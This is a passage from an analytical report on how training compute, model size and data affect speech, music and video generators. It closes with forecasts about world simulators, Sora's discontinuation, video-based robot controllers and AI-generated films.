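| Tokens per parameter at 10²⁰ FLOP | Order of 100 | 13 | About 360 |

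Under Apple's law, a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP should be trained on about 4.5 seconds of speech per parameter, compared with about 0.13 seconds under Manakul and colleagues' law. Diffusion probably explains some of this difference, since diffusion models of text also need more tokens per parameter than autoregressive ones. The studies also differ in their encoders, their data and whether the models were trained on any text. Without an experiment that varies these factors one at a time, a developer building a large speech model would have to fit a new law.

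### Did BASE TTS suddenly understand difficult sentences?

Some developers have reported that speech models gain abilities abruptly once they are large enough. Amazon made this claim for a model that reads text aloud. Łajszczak, Cámbara and colleagues (2024), in *BASE TTS*, compared three versions:

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 150 million | 400 million | 980 million |
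| Speech in training data | 1,000 hours | 10,000 hours | 100,000 hours |
| Naturalness, male voice (0–100) | 61.5 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Naturalness, female voice (0–100) | 68.1 | 72.0 | 72.3 |

The team wrote 20 difficult sentences in each of seven categories: questions, emotions, compound nouns, complex syntax, foreign words, unusual punctuation, and sounds such as "shh". An expert linguist scored each reading from 1 to 3. For a whispered "shh", 1 meant that the model did not produce a whisper, 2 that the whisper sounded unnatural, and 3 that it sounded natural.

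In every category, the small model averaged below 1.75 and the medium model averaged 1.75 or higher. Łajszczak and colleagues concluded that new abilities began to emerge between these two sizes. The large model improved a little further in most categories, but averaged only about 2 for emotions and sounds like "shh".

The medium model was clearly better, but the change may not have been sudden. There is no model between the small and medium ones, so a steady improvement over that range would look the same as a jump. The scale is also coarse, because a model that begins to soften its voice on "shh" may still score 1. Averaging over 20 sentences only partly solves this. When listeners rated the naturalness of the same difficult sentences from 0 to 100, the gains looked like ordinary diminishing returns, with a large first step and a small second one. But naturalness is broader than correct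 emphasis, so the two scores need not follow the same curve.

The improvement could also have come mostly from data. The medium model was trained on ten times as much speech as the small one but had only 2.7 times as many parameters. A thousand hours of speech may contain very few whispers or French phrases, and a larger network could not learn them without examples. Training the small network on 100,000 hours and the large one on 1,000 would have separated the effects of data and model size.

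### MiMo-Audio and the jump at 0.7 trillion tokens

Xiaomi made a stronger claim in *MiMo-Audio* (2025), which describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on more than 100 million hours of speech, a thousand times as much as Amazon used. The model can learn a task from examples in its input, without further training. For voice conversion, it is given 16 pairs of recordings in which two people say the same sentence, followed by a new sentence from the first person. It then has to repeat the new sentence in the second person's voice. Other tasks included translating speech and answering spoken exam questions aloud.

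Performance on these tasks was negligible until the model had trained on about 0.7 trillion tokens, then rose sharply and eventually levelled off. Xiaomi's developers call this a "GPT-3 moment" for speech, after the language model that made learning from a few examples famous.

The jump happened within a single training run, so it shows what happened as one model trained for longer, not what a larger model can do. The way the run was organised also offers a simpler explanation:

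1. Xiaomi started with MiMo-7B, a finished language model that could already answer exam questions in text.
2. In the first stage, the model learned to understand speech from 2.6 trillion tokens of speech and text. The loss covered only its text output, and the part that generates sound was not yet in training.
3. In the second stage, on 5 trillion tokens, the sound generator began to learn.

The model could not succeed at any task with a spoken answer until the sound generator worked, so the jump must have come in the second stage. For the exam questions, the jump may only show that the model could now say intelligibly the answers it could already give in text. The final scores fit this explanation, since the model answered 72.5% of the questions correctly when both question and answer were in text and 69.1% when both were spoken. Voice conversion is harder to explain this way, because training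 on text does not teach a model how voices sound.

Scoring could also make gradual progress look abrupt. A ten-word answer may count only if every word is clear, just as a picture may have to get every detail right. If the model's accuracy on each word then rises from 50% to 90%, its pass rate rises from about 0.1% to 35%. Apple's S-shaped curve has the same effect, since a steady fall in loss changes the score rapidly near the midpoint. Manakul and colleagues saw this in their common-sense test, where accuracy stayed at the chance level of 25% as the loss fell from 4.0 to 3.6, but rose to 32% by the time the loss reached 3.4. Plotting MiMo-Audio's loss on speech tokens next to its scores would show whether anything changed abruptly inside the model.

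The abilities are still real, and they may well require a lot of data. Manakul and colleagues found no strong emergent speech skills in SODA, but its largest model trained on about 300,000 hours of distinct recordings, less than 1% of Xiaomi's total. By the 6ND formula, MiMo-Audio's two stages took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, some 25 times as much as the largest SODA model. *MiMo-Audio* reports that the model still had trouble with complex sounds and with generating speech over background music.

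### MusicGen at three sizes

The clearest comparison of model sizes in music is from Meta. *Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (Copet, Kreuk and colleagues, 2023) describes MusicGen, an autoregressive model trained with 300 million, 1.5 billion and 3.3 billion parameters. Its encoder produces 50 frames per second, with four tokens in each frame. MusicGen predicts four tokens at each step, so 30 seconds of music takes 1,500 steps instead of the 6,000 needed to predict one token at a time.

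All three models trained for a million updates on batches of 192 clips, each 30 seconds long. That comes to 1.6 million hours of music, or about 80 passes over Meta's 20,000-hour dataset. The compute figures below are 6ND estimates that count each step as one token. Lower is better for both perplexity, a form of validation loss, and FAD, the audio equivalent of FID. Listeners rated the clips from 1 to 100.

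| | 300 million | 1.5 billion | 3.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Perplexity, Meta's test music | 56.1 | 48.4 | 46.1 |
| FAD, Meta's test music | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Listeners' rating, Meta's test music | 78.3 | 81.9 | 79.2 |
| FAD, MusicCaps | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Listeners' rating, MusicCaps | 78.4 | 80.7 | 84.8 |

On Meta's own test music, the automatic scores improved with model size, but listeners liked the middle model best. On MusicCaps, a public set of clips with text descriptions, listeners liked the largest model best, though FAD got steadily worse as size increased. Copet and colleagues suggest that FAD is misleading there because many MusicCaps recordings are noisy, so cleaner generated audio differs more from them.

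The disagreement between the two groups of listeners is harder to explain. The margins of error are about 1 to 1.5 points, too small to account for it. But listening tests vary in other ways. The 300-million-parameter model scored 78.3 in one round on Meta's test music and 79.7 in another, and the MusicCaps ratings covered only 40 clips. The only safe conclusion is that the 1.5-billion-parameter model sounded better than the 300-million-parameter one, as it did in both tests. Perplexity on unfamiliar music kept falling with size, so the 80 passes over the data had not made the largest model overfit enough to reverse its gains.

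More compute per clip could make up for a smaller model, as Peebles and Xie had found for images. When the 300-million-parameter model predicted all its tokens one at a time, which took four times as many steps, its FAD improved from 0.96 to 0.86, the same as the 1.5-billion-parameter model's. Listeners heard no difference in overall quality but thought the music fit the description better.

### Larger music models since MusicGen

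*YuE* (2025) describes a family of open models that generate whole songs with vocals. Listeners preferred songs from the 7-billion-parameter model to those from the 2-billion and 0.5-billion versions. The largest model also trained on 1.75 trillion tokens, compared with 500 billion for the others, so it used about 12 times as much compute as the middle model and 49 times as much as the smallest. The test does not show how much of the preference was due to model size and how much to training data. With only 30 songs per model, a narrow preference could also easily be due to chance.

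The same work shows that automatic scores are a poor substitute for listeners. Across the song generators it compared, FAD had almost no correlation with people's ratings of vocal and accompaniment quality (−0.11 and −0.15, where −1 would be perfect agreement).

The next version improved through a change of method. *YuE2* (2026) describes a model with about 3.6 billion parameters, half the size of the largest YuE, trained on 346,000 hours of music. Before generating any sound, the model writes a score with the song's melody, chords and structure. When experts compared songs the same trained model made with and without this planning step, they preferred the planned songs 49.3% of the time and the unplanned ones 34.6% of the time, with ties for the rest. When the system chose the best of eight songs, experts were almost evenly split between its choice and songs from Suno v5, a leading commercial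 generator. Planning helps because it settles the long-range structure in a short sequence before the model has to fill in thousands of acoustic details.

Researchers have studied written music a little more systematically. *MuPT* (2024) adapts Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to musical notation, where training data are scarce. *MuseCoco* (2023) reports that enlarging a model to 1.2 billion parameters made it follow instructions better. Notation leaves out the sound of the performance, so these results are little help in estimating how much compute is needed to train a model that generates recordings.

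The closest evidence on how compute affects sound effects comes from models that recognise sounds. In *LAION-Audio-XL* (2026), networks that match recordings with written descriptions barely improved on speech until training compute reached about 10¹⁸ FLOP, but improved on music and other sounds from the start. Generators might show the same difference, but a network can recognise a violin without being able to produce a convincing recording of one. Video models such as MAGI-2 also generate sound effects, but people rate the picture and sound together, so the ratings don't measure the sound separately.

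There seems to be no public study that trains music or sound-effect generators of many sizes at several fixed compute budgets, as Manakul and colleagues did for speech. Such a study would also need blind listening tests large enough to detect differences of a few points, since FAD does not rank models reliably. The best commercial systems are closed, so their success does not show how model size and compute affect quality. Epoch AI has not found any dedicated audio generator trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and MiMo-Audio used about a thirtieth of that amount, so nobody has publicly tested what audio models gain from compute on the scale of the largest language models.

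## Forecasts of what larger training runs will make possible

Companies train larger video models because they expect new abilities from them, such as simulating the physical world, controlling robots or making films. A forecast of this kind depends on four steps:

1. A company buys much more compute and spends it on a video model.
2. The model's loss falls about as far as smaller runs predicted.
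3. The videos improve as the loss falls.
4. The better model has the promised ability.

Even if each of the four steps had an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be only 41%. The second step has the most evidence, although Valeo's largest driving model improved over a third less than forecast. Forecasts of simulators, robots and films are mostly weaker at the first or last step.

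### From Sora to a world simulator

In its February 2024 report on Sora, OpenAI called the continued scaling of video models "a promising path" to capable simulators of the physical and digital world, including the animals and people in it. Such a simulator would have to predict what happens next in a situation and how that would change if someone acted differently. OpenAI gave no date or amount of compute, so no result could strictly prove the forecast wrong.

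The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is the GPT-1 of video* reports that the Sora team compared its model with OpenAI's first GPT language model and expected further abilities to emerge with scale. When OpenAI released Sora 2 in September 2025, it suggested that video might have jumped straight to its "GPT-3.5 moment", a reference to the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Language models took more than four years to make that jump, while Sora took 19 months. Without compute figures for the two Sora versions, outsiders cannot check whether the increase in scale was comparable.

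On the evidence available in 2024, the fourth step looked the weakest, because larger models in the tests by Kang and colleagues did better on new combinations of familiar objects but not on unfamiliar speeds. OpenAI's best reply would be that internet video covers so much that most new situations are combinations of familiar things. But the first step failed before anyone could test that reply at a much larger scale.

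### Why OpenAI closed Sora

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would discontinue Sora. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the app closed on 26 April, and the company set 24 September as the date when other developers would lose access to the model. CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app* quotes a statement in which a spokesperson mentioned growing demand for compute and said the Sora team would continue "world simulation research to advance robotics". Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Disney's planned $1 billion investment in OpenAI, part of a deal to license its characters for AI video, ended without any money changing hands.

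The Wall Street Journal investigated why OpenAI left video generation. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, Sora cost about $1 million a day, and its users fell from about a million to 500,000. OpenAI cancelled its training runs for new video models and moved the compute to coding and business products. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that the Sora team had proposed training a new model to make videos inside ChatGPT, but the company balked at the cost. By then, Sora 2 Pro ranked only 19th for generating video from text in the Artificial Analysis arena.

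In *Slopped Out*, Tangermann stresses another of the Journal's findings, that the deciding factor in the matter was OpenAI's wish to use the chips for a new general model, code-named Spud, rather than the bills or the copyright disputes.

Estimates of Sora's running costs differ widely. Sacra's *Why Sora failed* put them at $15 million a day, or about $1.30 and 40 minutes of chip time for each 10-second clip. At $1.30 a clip, $15 million would pay for 11.5 million clips a day. Even with a million daily users, each would have had to make more than 11 clips a day, when the app's free allowance was about five. A cost of $1 million a day is much more plausible, since it would pay for about 770,000 clips, or one or two per user after the number of users declined.

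Even at the lower figure, OpenAI was spending about as much on running Sora every two weeks as a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost at $2 per chip-hour. A forecast based only on the size of training run a company could afford will therefore omit much of the cost of a popular video product. The chips that serve the product's users are also unavailable for training.

The closure weakens any forecast that assumes spending on video will rise in step with total AI spending. OpenAI's total compute was growing, but coding and business products offered a better return. This reasoning may not apply to companies that earn most of their money from video. *Runway*, a 2026 essay that the video company Runway sponsored and its co-chief executive Anastasis Germanidis co-wrote, reports that the company added more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue in a single quarter. Google and xAI also kept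 developing video models after OpenAI stopped.

### How much compute will there be?

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives the most detailed public projection. It covers all kinds of "notable" models, meaning those that are widely used or cited, expensive to train, state of the art or historically important. The table shows its three scenarios for 2030.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
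|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training cluster | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| New models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total models above 10²⁶ FLOP | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the median scenario, the compute used in the largest training run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, which would make it about 2,000 times larger after five years. From 2030, growth in spending on the largest cluster slows to 20% a year because power and chips become scarce. In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters they were already building in 2025, but disappointing progress then stops them from spending more.

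Epoch AI lowered its first estimates by assuming less investment, because the training runs in its median and aggressive projections would together have needed an unreasonably large amount of electricity in 2030.

Published video runs have not kept up with this growth rate. If video runs had grown 4.6-fold a year from Movie Gen's level in October 2024, they would have reached about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP by November 2026. MAGI-2, released that month, used about a sixtieth of that. However, its developer, Sand.ai, is much smaller than Meta, which trained Movie Gen, and Google or ByteDance may have trained far larger video models without publishing how much compute they used.

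Epoch AI did not forecast how companies would divide their compute between video and other uses, so a smaller share for video would not contradict its projection. Video models could also keep growing with a smaller share. If the largest training run grew 2,000-fold and video's share fell to a tenth of its earlier level, the largest video run would still be 200 times larger than before.

A scaling law can predict the loss a model would reach after such an increase in compute. The formula that Ge and colleagues fitted for Chimera's video models predicts that going from 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP would remove about three-quarters of the reducible loss, but lower the total loss only from 0.128 to 0.125. This extrapolates far beyond their experiments, and even if it is right, nobody knows which abilities a model would gain as its loss falls by that amount.

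Larger runs also need more data. For a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the ratio of 200 tokens per parameter from the Abra image study gives a rough estimate:

1. The best model has about 910 billion parameters.
2. It trains on 200 times as many tokens, or 1.8 × 10¹⁴.
3. Movie Gen's encoder and patches turn one second of video at 768 pixels into about 4,600 tokens, so the model needs 11 million hours of video.
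4. At 256 pixels, a second is only 512 tokens, and the model needs about 100 million hours.

The true requirement is probably lower, because attention would take up a large part of the compute and a video model may need fewer tokens per parameter. Xiaomi has already trained a speech model on more than 100 million hours of recordings. Diffusion models also tolerate repeated training data well, at least at small sizes. A shortage of footage therefore seems unlikely to stop video models from growing in the next few years. Recordings that pair video with the actions that caused it, which matter most for simulators and robots, are much scarcer.

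### Runway's forecasts for 2030 and 2035

Runway has made the clearest dated forecast. *Introducing General World Models* (Germanidis, 2023) described the company's video model Gen-2 as a very early and limited world model, and listed the problems the company still had to solve, including consistent maps of an environment, ways to move around in it, and realistic human behaviour.

Runway's *Universal World Simulator* (December 2025) predicts that the company will need about five years to build interactive simulations that people cannot distinguish from the real world. Within ten years, Runway expects to simulate physics and biology accurately enough to solve a significant percentage of today's scientific problems. It assumes only "sufficient scale" and gives no figure for compute. It argues that predicting the next frame forces a model to learn how objects move and how actions cause effects.

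A year into the first forecast, Runway has made progress on interaction. *Our Research* describes GWM Worlds 2, a research preview from September 2026. A user describes a world, then moves the camera and types actions, and the model generates video and sound in response, at 720p and 24 frames per second. This addresses one of the problems from 2023. The model is still far from producing a simulation that nobody could tell from reality, and Runway has not published a test that would measure how quickly the gap is closing.

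The scientific forecast is weakest at the fourth step, because a simulation can look right and still give wrong quantities. Runway's *Accelerating robot policy evaluation* compares eight robot policies, the programs that decide a robot's movements, in the company's simulator. People who watched the simulated attempts correctly identified the best and worst policies and ranked the other six in nearly the right order. But Runway did not test whether the simulator predicts how often each policy succeeds, and the study covered only one type of robot arm working at a table.

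A simulator can rank two policies correctly even when its estimates are far off. If the policies succeed 60% and 40% of the time and the simulator predicts 90% and 70%, it still identifies the better one. But a biologist who wants to know whether a drug is toxic needs an accurate number. Ordinary video also leaves out most of what biology depends on, such as the chemistry inside a cell.

Runway's best reply is that text contains only what people already know, so discoveries require models that learn directly from observations. This is a good argument for training on observations, but it applies equally well to measurements from microscopes and sensors as to video. Runway also predicted that language models "will not get us there" in several fields, including robotics, and later events have made the prediction about robotics look doubtful.

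### Video models as robot controllers

Developers now have two main ways to build a general robot controller. One is a vision-language-action model, which adds a module that outputs movements to a network trained on images and text. The other is a world action model, which starts from a video generator and learns to predict both the next frames and the movements that lead to them. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* argues for the second approach on the grounds that a video model learns how the world changes, whereas a language-based model learns to describe it.

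Several results support using video:

- In *mimic-video* (2025), Pai, Achenbach and colleagues report that a controller built on a video model needs only a tenth as much robot data as a vision-language-action model.
- *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) describes DreamZero, which adapted to a new robot after 30 minutes of recordings.
- The Kempner Institute's *Large Video Planner* generates a video plan of how to do a task. On 100 unfamiliar tasks that outsiders suggested, 59.3% of its plans completed the task, compared with 39.3% for the next-best model.
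- Runway turned a 27-billion-parameter video model into Praxis-1, which it says is the best open robot model on a leaderboard called RoboLab-120. Developers still have to fine-tune it for each robot.

AI Central's *Specializing the Studio* reports that Black Forest Labs trained FLUX 3, released in July 2026, on images, video, sound and robot actions together. The company argues that this forces the model to learn physical dynamics, because sounds have to match visible events and movements have to obey physical constraints. A version for robots already sorts parts and fits electronic units at Audi. Adding actions to the training at first made the videos up to 10% worse, but their quality recovered after about 3,500 training steps.

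These results concern the method and the data, and none compares a small training run with a large one. Black Forest Labs' claim could be right even if a larger model performed no better. To test it, the company would have to train the same network with and without sound and actions, using equal compute, and measure how well each version models physics.

Dyna Robotics (2026) came closer to testing scale. The company trained versions of its DYNA-2 model on between 1,000 and 1 million hours of first-person human video. In one experiment, it then gave each version some robot training and measured its success on 14 tasks. Topic Queue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* gives the success rates in the table. The last row comes from the law that gmagazine quotes, in which prediction error on new human video falls as the number of hours to the power of −0.018.

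| Hours of video | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 14 tasks | 20% | 28% | 45% | 53% |
| Turning a key in a lockbox | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Prediction error (first version = 100) | 100 | 96 | 92 | 88 |

The success rate thus more than doubled with a 12% reduction in error, which supports the idea that small improvements in loss can matter a great deal. But Dyna's claim that performance rises "smoothly and predictably" fits the average better than the individual tasks. Nobody could have predicted the lockbox result from the first three versions. If the lockbox is one of the 14 tasks and all of them count equally, it accounts for about six of the last eight points, and the other 13 tasks gained less than two points on average. Dyna also varied the amount of footage, not the size of the model, so the experiment does not separate the effect of compute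 from the effect of more varied data.

OpenAI has changed its mind about video models as a basis for robotics. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports that at the start of 2026 the company's researchers thought models like Sora were the best basis. By November, they had found that general models such as GPT-6 Astra could control robots directly, and the company moved its robotics researchers into other teams. Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026) cites an Nvidia study in which an agent built on Astra succeeded at 74.8% of simulated object-handling tasks, compared with 51% for the best specialised robot model on the same benchmark.

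The most serious problem for forecasts that larger video models will lead to capable robots is that general models may reach that goal first. Video may teach useful physics, as the forecasters claim, but companies would then have less reason to pay for the next video training run. In March, OpenAI decided to keep the Sora team working on simulation for robots, and within eight months that decision had lost much of its rationale.

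Supporters of video models can reply that real robots need small, fast controllers, but this is a weak argument for much larger training runs unless developers can distil what a large video model learns into a small one. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that language models are slow and run on remote servers, so he still sees a place for small, specialised models on the robot. Black Forest Labs reports that its robot system reacts in 101 milliseconds on a single consumer graphics card.

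### Longer clips and whole films

Films are an obvious goal for video generators, but current models still generate only short clips. The table gives the maximum clip length for some of the main models since 2024.

| Model | Date | Longest single clip |
|---|---|---|
| Sora | February 2024 | 60 seconds in OpenAI's report |
| Movie Gen | October 2024 | 16 seconds |
| Sora 2 Pro | September 2025 | 25 seconds |
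| FLUX 3 | July 2026 | 20 seconds |
| Seedance 2.5 | July 2026 | 30 seconds (180 in a beta version) |
| MAGI-2 | November 2026 | 30 seconds |

The maximum length of generated video clips has grown slowly and unevenly. It tripled in about two and a half years, from Sora's first examples to Seedance's beta version. A 90-minute film is 30 times longer than Seedance's maximum. At the same rate, a model could generate one in a single clip in about 2034, but this estimate is little better than a guess because it is based on two data points.

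The compute for attention makes such long clips very expensive. Movie Gen's dimensions show how expensive, assuming that every token attends to every other:

1. A 90-minute film is about 340 times as long as a 16-second clip, so it has about 25 million tokens.
2. Attention takes about 340 times as much compute per token as in the short clip, or 2.9 × 10¹³ FLOP for a forward pass.
3. One pass over the whole film therefore takes about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is 200 times as much as processing it in separate 16-second clips.
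4. Training takes three times as much as a forward pass, or 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP per film.

Movie Gen's entire training compute would be enough to train on about 1,500 whole films once each, including the compute needed for attention. That is too few to support a forecast that a larger run of the same kind will generate a whole film in one clip. A different kind of attention would reduce the compute needed, and Chimera generated 30-second clips after training only on five-second ones, but nobody has shown that this works for clips hundreds of times longer.

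The best objection to this calculation is that a film doesn't have to be a single clip. Ordinary films consist of many short shots, and AI Central describes creators who use one model for camera movement, another for dialogue and a third for scenes with sound. FLUX 3 can chain clips while keeping the same visual references, and Seedance 2.5 accepts up to 50 reference images, sounds and other files to keep characters and objects consistent.

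Consistency between clips then becomes the main difficulty. A 90-minute film needs 180 clips of 30 seconds. If each has a 5% chance of a visible mistake, such as a changed face or a missing prop, the film will have nine clips with mistakes on average. An editor can find and regenerate those clips. Without an editor, a system would produce a film with no mistakes about once in 10,000 attempts. Forecasts that AI will help people make films therefore depend on far less improvement in the models than forecasts that it will produce a complete film from one prompt.

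Some investors are backing tools for filmmakers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI was discussing giving a startup access to Sora to build and sell these tools. The startup's founders include the film producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Bill Peebles, who helped invent the diffusion transformer and later led research on Sora. The startup would use a model that OpenAI has already trained and stopped improving, so its success would depend more on how well it can adapt Sora to filmmakers' work than on a larger training run.
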